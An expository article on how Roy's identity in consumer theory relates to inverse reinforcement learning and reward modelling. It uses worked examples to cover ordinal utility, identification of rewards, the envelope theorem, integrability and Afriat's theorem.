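# Roy's identity and inverse reinforcement learning: what choices reveal about a utility or reward function

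## What do Roy's identity and reward inference each try to do?

Roy's identity is a result in consumer theory, the branch of microeconomics that studies how people divide their money among goods. It derives the quantity of each good a consumer buys from a single function, which gives how well off the consumer can be at each set of prices and each income. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a record of what an agent did and looks for the reward function the agent was maximising. A related practice, reward modelling, fits a numerical score to people's judgements of AI outputs.

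Roy's identity and reward inference both connect choices with numbers for how good an outcome is, and many different sets of numbers fit the same choices. In Roy's identity, the arbitrary part of the numbers cancels in a division. The question is whether the part that cancels is also the part of a reward that no behaviour can reveal. No published work seems to address the question in this form, so the answer must come from the mathematics and from results that economists and computer scientists proved separately.

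### Preferences, utility and demand

A shopper has $40 to spend on coffee at $4 a bag and bread at $2 a loaf. Prices and income determine the budget, the set of all combinations of coffee and bread (economists call them bundles) that cost $40 or less. The shopper's preference is a ranking of bundles. A utility function represents that ranking by assigning every bundle a number, with higher numbers for preferred bundles.

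Suppose utility is the number of bags of coffee multiplied by the number of loaves of bread. The best bundle the shopper can afford is then 5 bags and 10 loaves, with a utility of 50. If coffee goes up to $5, the shopper buys 4 bags and the same 10 loaves, and utility drops to 40. The shopper's demand is what they buy at given prices and income. The indirect utility function, written v(p, m), is the highest utility they can reach given the list of prices p and income m, which is 50 in the first case and 40 in the second. For this shopper, v(p, m) equals m² divided by four times the product of the two prices.

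The shopper's choices depend on how the bundles rank, not on the particular values 50 and 40. Squaring every bundle's utility turns these values into 2,500 and 1,600, and taking logarithms turns them into about 3.91 and 3.69, but the shopper buys exactly the same things because the ranking stays the same. A utility function is ordinal if only the ranking has meaning, so any increasing transformation of it serves equally well. It is cardinal if ratios of differences also have meaning, so that only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Squaring preserves the ranking but changes the ratios of differences. For example, utilities of 40, 50 and 60 are evenly spaced, but their squares are 900 and then 1,100 apart.

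Samuelson (1965), in *Using Full Duality to Show that Simultaneously Additive Direct and Indirect Utilities*, described indirect utility, v, as the maximised value of the consumer's ordinal utility, so v is as arbitrary as the function behind it. Roy's identity derives the consumer's purchases, which are not arbitrary, from v by dividing the rate at which v falls as a price rises by the rate at which v grows with income.

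Giovanni Antonelli, a civil engineer from Pisa, derived Roy's identity in an 1886 manuscript that he circulated privately. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, he was probably also the first to pose the reverse problem of deducing a utility function from a demand function, which economists call the integrability problem. Over the following decades, writers in Russia, the United States, France and Sweden rediscovered indirect utility, mostly unaware of one another. The identity is named after the French economist René Roy, who published it in a 1942 book and returned to it in an *Econometrica* article, *La distribution du revenu entre les divers biens* (1947).

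### Sequential choice and reward

Unlike the shopper, who chooses once, an agent in reinforcement learning chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects what it can do later. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that gives less weight to later rewards.

A small example is loosely based on a problem that the economist John Rust studied in the 1980s. Each year, a bus company's engine is either sound or worn, and the manager either keeps it or replaces it. If the manager keeps a sound engine, it has an even chance of being worn the next year. A worn engine stays worn until the manager replaces it. The example uses a discount factor γ of one half to keep the arithmetic short, so a reward next year counts half as much as the same reward now.

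| Engine | Action | Reward | Engine next year | Occupancy under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Keep | 10 | Sound or worn, equally likely | 1.6 |
| Sound | Replace | 0 | Sound | 0 |
| Worn | Keep | 2 | Worn | 0 |
| Worn | Replace | 0 | Sound | 0.4 |

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy in the example is to keep a sound engine and replace a worn one. A manager who starts with a sound engine and follows this policy earns an expected discounted total of 16, compared with about 14.7 for a manager who never replaces the engine.

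The last column of the table shows the best policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later years weighted less according to the discount factor γ. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value, here 1.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 16. The same calculation works for any policy and any reward, so the occupancy measure is this kind of agent's closest equivalent to a basket of purchases. Some authors rescale the measure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) multiplies every entry by 1 − γ so that the entries form a probability distribution. Here, that would turn 1.6 and 0.4 into 0.8 and 0.2.

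### From behaviour back to a reward

Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for a good policy. This is reasonable in chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. For most tasks, nobody knows what numbers to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from earlier work on learning from human preferences, in which the theory contains no guidance on the right reward for a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

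Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), the learner knows everything in the Markov decision process except the reward. It sees either the expert's policy or recorded state-action sequences, and must find the reward that best explains them. The survey's running example is a car that has to merge onto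 a crowded motorway and would do better if it knew what the driver in the next lane cares about.

According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued for inferring the reward rather than simply copying the behaviour because a reward transfers better than a policy. A small change in the surroundings can make a learned policy useless, while the aims behind it stay the same. Economists do much the same thing for a similar reason, and call it dynamic discrete choice. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those owners would do under other taxes. Kang proves that the economists' model and a widely used version of inverse reinforcement learning make identical predictions about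 behaviour if the randomness in choice takes a matching form in both.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Reward modelling works from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People look at two answers from an AI system and mark the better one, and the developer fits a function, the reward model, whose scores predict those choices. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed, as a research direction, learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. The two kinds of evidence are compatible in principle, and researchers still work on both for language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align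 AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) derived a reward from demonstrations alone. They described each answer by eight features, such as its length and a rating of its helpfulness, and trained a simple classifier to tell demonstration answers, written by GPT-5.1, from those of a smaller model. An answer's reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it was a demonstration. After ordinary training on 4,000 demonstrations, the small model beat its original version in 79.0 percent of decided comparisons, which another AI model judged. Further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8 percent.

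That experiment also shows the difference between ordinal and cardinal uses of a score. Wiliński and colleagues used the same kind of score in both ways. In one test, they drew sixteen candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters there, as it does for the shopper, and they point out that taking the logarithm of the scores doesn't change which answer is kept. They also trained the model to raise its average score while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. An average depends on the spacing between scores, so taking the logarithm can change the result of training.

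### What it means to identify a reward

Economists say that data identify a quantity when an unlimited amount of the same kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. If a quantity is not identified, collecting more of the same data will not determine it.

As an illustration, suppose that experiments could settle only the ratio between any two temperature differences. They would show that the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20. The ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 68 to 104 and 50 to 68. The experiments identify this ratio, but people have to set the zero point and the size of a degree by convention. A convention that selects one function from a set of functions that fit the data equally well is called a normalisation.

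Rewards need normalisations too. Economists commonly treat the reward of one action in each state as known, often zero, as the engine example does with replacement. Kang stresses that this is a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences over actions. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what the agent will do in a new environment. The two statements are compatible, but they show a limit of the comparison with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree about every future experiment, whereas two rewards that explain the same behaviour need only agree about behaviour in the environment where it was observed.

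Rawat and Rust write behaviour as a function of its ingredients, π = f(γ, r, p), where π is the policy, γ the discount factor (β in their notation), r the reward and p the transition probabilities. Identifying the ingredients means inverting f, which is impossible without further assumptions. Even if γ and p are known, the policy in the engine example has too few numbers to determine the reward. The reward function contains four, while even a policy that randomises between actions contains only two, one probability for each state.

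Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation to Russell's 1998 abstract.

Roy's identity goes from utility to choices, while reward inference works backward from choices to a reward. If two utility functions lead to the same purchases at all prices and incomes, no analysis of purchase records can tell them apart. For example, any increasing transformation of a shopper's utility leaves their purchases unchanged, so those purchases can't show which version is the true one, if there is a true one. Similarly, two rewards that lead to the same policy can't be told apart by observing the choices made under it.

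Knowing some changes to the reward that leave choices the same does not show that there are no others. In the engine example, doubling all four rewards or adding 3 to each leaves the best policy the same. But the manager would also still replace a worn engine if only the reward for running it changed, from the table's 2 to any other number below 4. Changing that one reward from 2 to 3 is not a change of unit or zero point, so the manager's behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined than its unit and zero point.

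To show that choices reveal everything else, one has to prove that any two functions that produce the same choices differ only by the changes already listed. This is usually harder than showing that the listed changes preserve choices. For agents whose choices are partly random, Kang verifies in a few lines of algebra that a certain family of changes to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, and relies on separate theorems, by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues, for the claim that no other changes do.

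The answer also depends on what the observer sees. A demand function gives the shopper's choices at every combination of prices and income, whereas the manager's logbook covers one kind of engine that wears out at one rate.

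## Why does Roy's identity divide by the marginal utility of income?

If the price of a good rises by one cent, a shopper who buys 25 units needs 25 cents more to keep buying the same things. The shopper therefore loses about as much utility as if their income had fallen by 25 cents instead. Roy's identity expresses this in terms of derivatives and divides by ∂v/∂m, the marginal utility of income.

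### Deriving the identity

The shopper chooses quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, to make utility u(x) as large as possible without spending more than their income m. Total spending is p·x, the sum of each price times its quantity. The usual way to solve such a problem is to write down a function called the Lagrangian:

L = u(x) + λ(m − p·x)

The multiplier on the budget constraint, λ, is the value, in utility, of each unspent dollar. Border (2020), in *Duality Approach to Demand Properties*, derives Roy's identity from the Lagrangian in a few lines, assuming a single best bundle that contains some of every good.

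At the best bundle, the derivative of L with respect to each quantity is zero, so ∂u/∂xᵢ = λpᵢ for every good i. The last dollar spent on each good therefore adds the same utility, λ. If it added more on coffee than on bread, the shopper could gain by moving a dollar from bread to coffee. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, credits this condition to Hermann Gossen, who published it in 1854.

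Now let income rise slightly. The quantities change, and the gain in utility is the sum over all goods of ∂u/∂xᵢ times ∂xᵢ/∂m. Since ∂u/∂xᵢ = λpᵢ, that gain equals λ times the extra spending per extra dollar of income. The shopper spends the whole dollar, so

∂v/∂m = λ

Next let the price of good i rise slightly, with income unchanged. The gain or loss in utility is again λ times the value, at the old prices, of the changes in quantity. Total spending has to stay at m, but each of the xᵢ units now costs more, which adds xᵢ dollars of spending per dollar of price rise. The changes in quantity must save exactly that much, so

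∂v/∂pᵢ = −λxᵢ

Dividing ∂v/∂pᵢ by ∂v/∂m removes λ and leaves Roy's identity:

xᵢ = −(∂v/∂pᵢ) / (∂v/∂m)

Dividing by the marginal utility of income also gives demand the right units. Suppose utility is measured in utils. The marginal utility of income is then in utils per dollar. A price is in dollars per unit of the good, so ∂v/∂pᵢ is in utils times units of the good, divided by dollars. Dividing this by utils per dollar leaves units of the good. The utils have to cancel because, as Levin and Milgrom (2004) put it in *Consumer Theory*, they have no real meaning.

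### Why re-optimising has no first-order effect

A quicker way to get both derivatives is to hold the bundle and λ fixed and differentiate L with respect to m or pᵢ, which gives λ and −λxᵢ respectively. The envelope theorem justifies this shortcut. By this theorem, a small change in a parameter, such as a price, alters the best attainable value only through its direct effect. The shopper also chooses a new best bundle, but this change in the solution has no first-order effect on the value (Oyama 2024, lecture slides *Envelope Theorem*).

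To illustrate "first-order", suppose a shopper has $100, good 1 costs $2, good 2 costs $5, and utility is u = √(x₁x₂). This is the square root of the earlier coffee-and-bread utility, so it ranks bundles the same way, and the shopper again spends half their income on each good. They buy 25 units of good 1 and 10 of good 2, which gives a utility of √250, or about 15.81.

Suppose the price of good 1 rises. A stubborn shopper keeps buying 25 units of good 1 and covers the extra cost by buying less of good 2. A flexible shopper chooses the best bundle at the new prices.

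| Rise in the price of good 1 | Utility lost by the stubborn shopper | Utility lost by the flexible shopper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.8114 | 0.7358 | 0.0756 |
| $0.02 | 0.0793 | 0.0785 | 0.0008 |

When the price rise is a tenth as large, the loss is about a tenth as large, but the benefit of flexibility is only about a hundredth as large. For a small enough rise, the benefit is negligible compared with the loss. As the rise shrinks, both losses divided by the price rise approach λx₁ = 0.158 × 25 = 3.95 utils per dollar.

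The shopper starts with the bundle that maximizes utility, where moving a dollar from one good to the other gains as much utility as it loses. So when a price rises slightly, it makes almost no difference to utility which good the shopper cuts back on.

The derivation so far has used the derivatives of u and of the quantities, but the identity needs neither. Let x̄ be the best bundle at prices p and income m. Change the prices to p′ and give the shopper exactly p′·x̄, enough to buy the old bundle. They can do no worse than before, so v(p′, p′·x̄) is at least v(p, m), and the two are equal when p′ = p. As a function of p′, then, v(p′, p′·x̄) is at its lowest when p′ = p. If v is differentiable, its slope there must be zero in the direction of every price:

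∂v/∂pᵢ + x̄ᵢ ∂v/∂m = 0

Rearranging gives Roy's identity again. *On the equality of Clarke and Greenberg-Pierskalla differentials* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) starts its proof of the identity from the same comparison. The comparison also gives the ratio a meaning that doesn't depend on any utility scale. The ratio is the extra income, per dollar of price rise, that would leave the shopper as well off as before. Finding that amount only requires knowing when the shopper is indifferent, and a ranking is enough for that.

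A similar argument works for problems without a budget. Osborne's tutorial *Mathematical methods for economic theory* uses it to show that the envelope formula can hold even if the best choice isn't unique or isn't a differentiable function of the parameter. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proves that the formula holds wherever the maximum value is differentiable, for any set of available choices. *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (Sinander, 2022) proves a version in which the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition for the choice.

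### What the division removes

Let φ be any differentiable function with a positive slope everywhere, and replace the utility function u by φ(u), which leaves the shopper's purchases unchanged. Indirect utility becomes φ(v), and by the chain rule its derivatives are

∂φ(v)/∂pᵢ = φ′(v) ∂v/∂pᵢ  and  ∂φ(v)/∂m = φ′(v) ∂v/∂m

Both contain the factor φ′(v), which therefore cancels when one is divided by the other.

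In the example, indirect utility is v = m / (2√(p₁p₂)). The table compares v with two transformations, 2 ln v and v². The coffee-and-bread shopper's indirect utility is v².

| Indirect utility | Value at m = $100 | ∂/∂p₁ | Marginal utility of income | Demand for good 1 | Marginal utility of income at m = $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 15.81 | −3.95 | 0.158 | 25 | 0.158 |
| 2 ln v | 5.52 | −0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.01 |
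| v² | 250 | −125 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

A change of unit, such as counting utility in hundredths of a util, would multiply both derivatives by the same constant at all prices and incomes. The factor φ′(v) can vary with the level of utility. For v², it is 2v, which is about 31.6 when income is $100 and 63.2 when income is $200. The division cancels this factor too, as long as it is always positive. Showing this requires the chain rule, because the earlier argument from units covers only a constant factor. There is less freedom to transform the rewards of an agent that adds them up over time, because stretching some rewards more than others can change which total is larger.

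We can also see what remains by listing the derivatives with respect to p₁, p₂ and m together. They are (−3.95, −1.58, 0.158) for v, (−0.5, −0.2, 0.02) for 2 ln v, and (−125, −50, 5) for v². All three are multiples of (−25, −10, 1), so the transformation changes the vector's length but not its direction. Dividing each vector by its last entry, the marginal utility of income, gives (−25, −10, 1), whose first two entries are the purchases with a minus sign.

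Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build this into their definitions. They replace the derivative with a substitute, due to Greenberg and Pierskalla, that depends only on which values of a function are higher than others, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Where a function has a nonzero gradient, the substitute consists of all positive multiples of that gradient, under mild conditions. They use it to extend Roy's identity to settings with infinitely many goods.

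The right-hand column of the table shows that when income doubles, the marginal utility of income stays constant for v, halves for 2 ln v and doubles for v², even though purchases are identical in all three cases. So demand does not show whether an extra dollar adds less utility as the shopper gets richer. Levin and Milgrom note that the concept mattered historically because utilitarians expected it to guide income redistribution, but they find nothing in the theory of consumer choice to justify that use.

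Demand can still rule out some patterns in the marginal utility of income. For v, the marginal utility of income depends on prices but not on income, and it falls from 0.158 to 0.079 if the price of good 1 rises from $2 to $8. McFadden shows that it can be constant in both income and the price of good 1 only if the demand for good 1 doesn't depend on income. The shopper in the example always spends half their income on good 1, so no choice of φ can make their marginal utility of income constant in both.

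The cancellation also requires both derivatives to be taken at the same prices and income, so it fails for larger changes. One measure of harm that McFadden proposes divides the whole change in utility between two situations by the marginal utility of income in the first situation. If the price of good 1 rises from $2 to $8, the loss by this measure is $50 for v, $69.31 for 2 ln v and $37.50 for v². McFadden avoids this ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance so that utility at the baseline prices equals income, which makes the loss here $50.

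### Shephard's lemma needs no division

The shopper's problem has a counterpart in which utility is the constraint and money is the objective. Instead of asking how much utility $100 can buy, ask how little money can buy a given level of utility U. The answer, as a function of prices and U, is the expenditure function e(p, U). Its derivative with respect to a price is the quantity in the cheapest bundle that reaches U:

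∂e/∂pᵢ = hᵢ(p, U)

This is Shephard's lemma, named after Ronald Shephard, who proved the corresponding result for a firm's costs. The quantity hᵢ is called compensated demand because it is what the shopper would buy if their income adjusted to keep them equally well off.

For the shopper in the example, e(p, U) = 2U√(p₁p₂). Reaching a utility of 15.81 at prices of $2 and $5 costs $100, and the derivative of expenditure with respect to p₁ is U√(p₂/p₁), which is 25. This derivative doesn't need to be divided by the marginal utility of income because expenditure is already in dollars, and dollars divided by dollars per unit gives units of the good. Squaring the utility function changes the target utility from 15.81 to 250, but the same bundles reach it at the same cost, so the derivative is still 25.

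The arbitrary scale now appears in the other derivative of e, ∂e/∂U. In Border's version of the problem, this derivative is the multiplier on the utility constraint. It gives the cost of one more util and is the reciprocal of the marginal utility of income at the same bundle. In the example, this cost is $6.32 for the square-root utility, $50 for the logarithmic version and $0.20 for the squared version.

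Roy's identity follows from Shephard's lemma. Someone who has just enough money to reach U reaches exactly U, so v(p, e(p, U)) = U. Differentiating both sides with respect to pᵢ, with U fixed, gives

∂v/∂pᵢ + (∂v/∂m)(∂e/∂pᵢ) = 0

and so ∂e/∂pᵢ equals −(∂v/∂pᵢ)/(∂v/∂m). The division in Roy's identity converts a loss of utility into the amount of money that would make up for it. Shephard's lemma starts from that amount.

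The drawback of compensated demand is that it holds utility fixed, and Border points out that the level of utility is in principle unobservable. Compensated demand equals ordinary demand at the starting point but not after a price change. If the price of good 1 rises from $2 to $8, the shopper in the example buys 6.25 units with the same $100. To stay as well off as before, they would need $200 and would buy 12.5 units.

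The division is also unnecessary in two related cases. Osborne derives a firm's use of an input by differentiating its maximum profit with respect to the input's price, a result known as Hotelling's lemma. Profit, like expenditure, is measured in money. If a consumer's utility is the value of the goods minus what they cost, utility is also measured in money, so the marginal utility of income is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing.

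### When the identity fails

Levin and Milgrom state Roy's identity for positive prices, assuming that indirect utility is differentiable at the given prices and income and that the marginal utility of income is positive. The best bundle is then unique, and the identity gives it.

The marginal utility of income can be zero just because of how the utility function is written. Levin and Milgrom's example subtracts a constant from utility and cubes the result. For the shopper above, let the new utity be (u − √250)³. This is an increasing transformation, so the shopper still buys 25 units of good 1. But the slope of a cube is zero at zero, so at an income of $100 both derivatives are zero and Roy's identity becomes 0/0. At any slightly different income, the identity works as before. This is why φ must have a positive slope everywhere, not just be increasing.

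Satiation is a more serious problem. Suppose a shopper wants exactly 10 units of each of two goods. At prices of $2 and $5 this costs $70, so a shopper with $100 has $30 left over. Small changes in prices or income don't affect their utility, so both derivatives are zero for every utility function that represents these preferences, and no relabelling can make the identity work. Levin and Milgrom normally exclude such cases by assuming local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has a better one close to it. As the cube example shows, this doesn't guarantee a positive marginal utility of income. A sufficient condition is that, at every bundle, a little more of at least one good would raise utility at a positive rate.

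The other condition fails when indirect utility has a kink. The most common cause is a tie between bundles. Suppose a shopper with $40 regards two brands of coffee as identical, and both cost $4 a bag. They might buy anywhere from 0 to 10 bags of brand A and spend the rest on brand B. If utility is the total number of bags, a small cut in the price of A raises utility at a rate of 2.5 per dollar, while a small increase has no effect because the shopper can switch to B. Dividing these two rates by the marginal utility of income, 0.25, gives 10 and 0. These are the largest and smallest amounts of A the shopper might buy, so the single number in Roy's identity becomes a range. Goods sold only in whole units produce kinks in the same way, at prices where the buyer is indifferent between buying one more and not.

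Roy's identity can hold even when the utility function itself has a kink. Someone who wants left and right shoes only in pairs has the utility min(x₁, x₂), which has a kink at every bundle they would choose. Their indirect utility is m/(p₁ + p₂), which is smooth, and Roy's identity correctly gives m/(p₁ + p₂) shoes of each kind.

The maximum value of an optimisation problem can have a kink even when the problem has exactly one solution, as *On the (Non-)Differentiability of the Optimal Value Function* (Oyama and Takenawa, 2018) shows by example. For the consumer's problem, Oyama shows that maximum utility is differentiable if utility is continuous and locally non-satiated, the best bundle is unique, and, for some good in that bundle, the derivative of utility exists nearby and is continuous at the bundle. Shephard's lemma holds under weaker conditions. It is enough that the cheapest bundle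 is unique and that utility satisfies a weak form of continuity, which allows it to jump in one direction.

Exceptions to the identity may be rare in practice. McFadden proves that, under his assumptions about preferences, they form a set of measure zero. A combination of prices and income drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has probability 0 of being an exception.

All of this assumes that every unit of a good has the same price. The price of a house, however, may rise along a curve as, for example, the local air gets cleaner. *Empirical Welfare Analysis with Hedonic Budget Constraints* (2024) extends Roy's identity to this case by considering a small change to the whole price curve, which may raise some prices and lower others. The resulting loss of utility, divided by the marginal utility of income, equals the change in the price of the option the buyer chose. The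 original identity is the special case where every unit has the same price, so a one-cent rise makes 25 units cost 25 cents more.

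## What can be recovered about a consumer's utility from demand?

Roy's identity gives a shopper's purchases once the indirect utility function v is known. An analyst with purchase records has the opposite problem, because they know the demand function and want to find v. For a shopper who buys x units of good 1 at price p, the identity then becomes a differential equation in which v is the unknown:

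∂v/∂p + x(p, m) ∂v/∂m = 0

### Solving for indirect utility

Take the shopper who spends half their income on each of two goods, and keep the price of good 2 at $5. Their demand for good 1 is x = m/(2p). By the equation above, v stays constant if income rises by x dollars per dollar of price rise. Someone who keeps compensating the shopper in this way as the price changes moves them along an indifference curve, drawn in terms of price and income instead of quantities. Its slope is

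dm/dp = m/(2p)

In proportional terms, income has to grow half as fast as the price, so m = K√p for some constant K. If the price quadruples, income has to double. Each curve has its own K, equal to m/√p, and the shopper is better off on a curve with a higher K. With an income of $100, K is 70.7 when good 1 costs $2 and 35.4 when it costs $8.

The solutions to Roy's identity for this demand with a positive marginal utility of income are exactly the functions v = F(m/√p) with F′ > 0. A solution must be constant along each curve, so it can depend only on K, and it must increase with K because more income at the same price makes the shopper better off. The demand function therefore identifies the curves and their order, but not the utility values assigned to them.

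We can also recover a utility function for bundles from the same label. A shopper who buys x₁ and x₂ units must have an income of 10x₂, since half of it buys good 2 at $5, and the price of good 1 must be 5x₂/x₁. Substituting these into m/√p gives about 4.47√(x₁x₂), which is the square-root utility function in a different unit. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, does this calculation for a shopper who spends any fixed share of income on good 1.

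### Utility in dollars

A more convenient label for each curve is the income at which it crosses a chosen reference price. This label is called money-metric utility, and it is the income that would make the shopper as well off at the reference price as they are at the actual price. If the reference price of good 1 is $2, money-metric utility is m√(2/p). A shopper with $100 who faces a price of $8 is as well off as they would be with $50 at the reference price of $2.

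With a reference price of $8 instead, the shopper's money-metric utility is $200 before the price rise and $100 after it. Every value in this example doubles, which is only a change of unit. If demand is not a straight-line function of income, changing the reference price can also stretch some parts of the scale more than others. But it never changes the ranking of situations because, as Border proves, the indifference curves cannot cross.

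Money-metric utility is measured in dollars at a reference price, and the choice of that price is a normalisation. By definition, the marginal utility of income at the reference price is 1 at every income. So although its dollar units make the measure look cardinal, it gives no evidence on whether an extra dollar matters less to the shopper when they are richer. This becomes a problem when economists add such measures across people.

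### Three measures of the same loss

Suppose the price of good 1 rises from $2 to $8 while income stays at $100. Money-metric utility gives two measures of the shopper's loss. The equivalent variation is the most they would give up at the old price to avoid the rise, here $50. The compensating variation is the extra income they would need at the new price to be as well off as before, here $100. John Hicks introduced both measures in 1939.

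An older measure is the area under the demand curve between the two prices. Each one-cent rise costs the consumer about one cent per unit bought, and adding up these costs from $2 to $8 gives the area under x = 50/p, which is 50 ln 4, or $69.31. McFadden traces this measure to Jules Dupuit, who published it in 1844 with a demand curve for toll bridge crossings.

Each of the three measures is a sum of small price rises multiplied by quantities, but the quantities differ. The area under the demand curve uses what the shopper buys with $100 as the price rises and they become worse off. The compensating variation uses what they would buy if someone kept them as well off as before the rise, and the equivalent variation uses what they would buy if they were as badly off all along as they are after it.

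| Measure | What stays fixed | Units bought at $2 | Units bought at $8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent variation | Utility after the rise | 12.5 | 6.25 | $50 |
| Area under the demand curve | Income | 25 | 6.25 | $69.31 |
| Compensating variation | Utility before the rise | 25 | 12.5 | $100 |

McFadden shows that each measure is the same change in utility divided by the marginal utility of income at a different point. For v = m/(2√(5p)), utility falls from 15.81 to 7.91. Dividing this fall by the marginal utility of income gives $50 at the old price, where the marginal utility is 0.158, and $100 at the new price, where it is 0.079. The area corresponds to an intermediate value of 0.114, the marginal utility of income when good 1 costs about $3.84. A different choice of v would change the utility levels and marginal utilities, but not the three dollar amounts.

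The measures agree if demand for the good doesn't depend on income. Border gives another example of this, a straight-line demand curve. If a shopper buys 10 − p units at any income, a price rise from $2 to $4 costs them $14 by all three measures, because compensating them doesn't change how much of the good they buy. The measures also nearly agree for small price changes. For the shopper who spends half their income on each good, a two-cent rise from $2 costs 49.6, 49.8 or 49.9 cents, depending on the measure.

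McFadden recommends the compensating variation if the shopper receives compensation before choosing at the new price, and the equivalent variation if they receive it before choosing at the old price. None of the three measures requires a cardinal utility function.

### Which demand functions come from a utility function?

With several prices, there is one differential equation for each good, ∂m/∂pᵢ = xᵢ(p, m), and a single function has to solve them all. This is possible only if the total compensation doesn't depend on the order in which prices change. Suppose the shopper has $100, and good 1 rises from $2 to $8 while good 2 rises from $5 to $20. Whichever price rises first, the income they need goes from $100 to $200 and then to $400. For an arbitrary demand function, the two orders could give different totals, and then no utility function could explain the purchases.

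Economists check this with the Slutsky matrix, whose entries are

σᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m

Each entry is the rate at which purchases of good i change when the price of good j rises and income rises just enough to make up for it. At the original prices and an income of $100, the shopper's matrix is

| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of good 1 | −6.25 | 2.5 |
| Purchases of good 2 | 2.5 | −1 |

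The matrix is symmetric because the two off-diagonal entries are equal. If the shopper spends their whole income and doesn't react to a change of currency, symmetry is automatic with two goods but can fail with three or more. The matrix is also negative semidefinite, which means that for any list of price changes z₁, z₂ and so on, the sum of all the terms σᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ is zero or negative. In particular, a compensated rise in a good's own price never makes the shopper buy more of it.

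Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1971 that these two conditions, with some regularity conditions, guarantee that a utility function exists. In Border's statement of their theorem, the shopper must spend all their income, and demand must be differentiable in prices and income everywhere. Within any range of prices bounded above and away from zero, the response of demand to income must also stay below some fixed limit at all incomes. The shopper's purchases are then the unique best choice in every budget under some utility function. That function is defined only for bundles the shopper would buy at some prices and income.

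Symmetry ensures that the differential equations have a solution near any starting point. The limit on how strongly demand responds to income lets that solution extend to all prices. Without this limit, the compensating income might become infinite at a finite price. Negative semidefiniteness ensures that the resulting utility function generates the demand. Border uses it to derive the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a shopper buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, they buy the other only when they can't afford the first.

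*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) traces this kind of condition to a 1938 article by Samuelson and describes Hurwicz and Uzawa's article as the leading modern treatise on integrability. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) relaxes the requirement that demand be differentiable. It requires the Slutsky conditions only almost everywhere, so demand functions can have kinks.

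Under these conditions, a shopper's purchases at every combination of prices and income identify their ranking of the bundles they might buy, but nothing more.

### Afriat's theorem for finite data

Real purchase records cover only a few combinations of prices and income. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 exactly when such records are consistent with maximising utility. Without some restriction on utility, every record would be consistent, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, just as any behaviour is optimal under an all-zero reward. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) excludes this case by assuming local non-satiation.

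A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any bundle that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of these preferences that returns to its starting bundle and contains a strict preference. Suppose a shopper buys 2 bags of coffee and 4 loaves of bread when coffee costs $1 and bread costs $2. When the prices are swapped, they buy 4 bags and 2 loaves. They spend $10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost only $8. Each bundle is therefore revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

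Let xᵗ be the bundle the shopper buys in observation t, at prices pᵗ. Afriat's theorem states that the records satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

These are Afriat's inequalities. From numbers that satisfy them, the analyst can construct a utility function whose value at any bundle x is the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all observations t. This function is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, so repeating the same addition to a bundle never raises utility by more than it did the time before. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that these properties have no testable implications of their own, because if any locally non-satiated preference explains the purchases, so does a utility function with all three properties.

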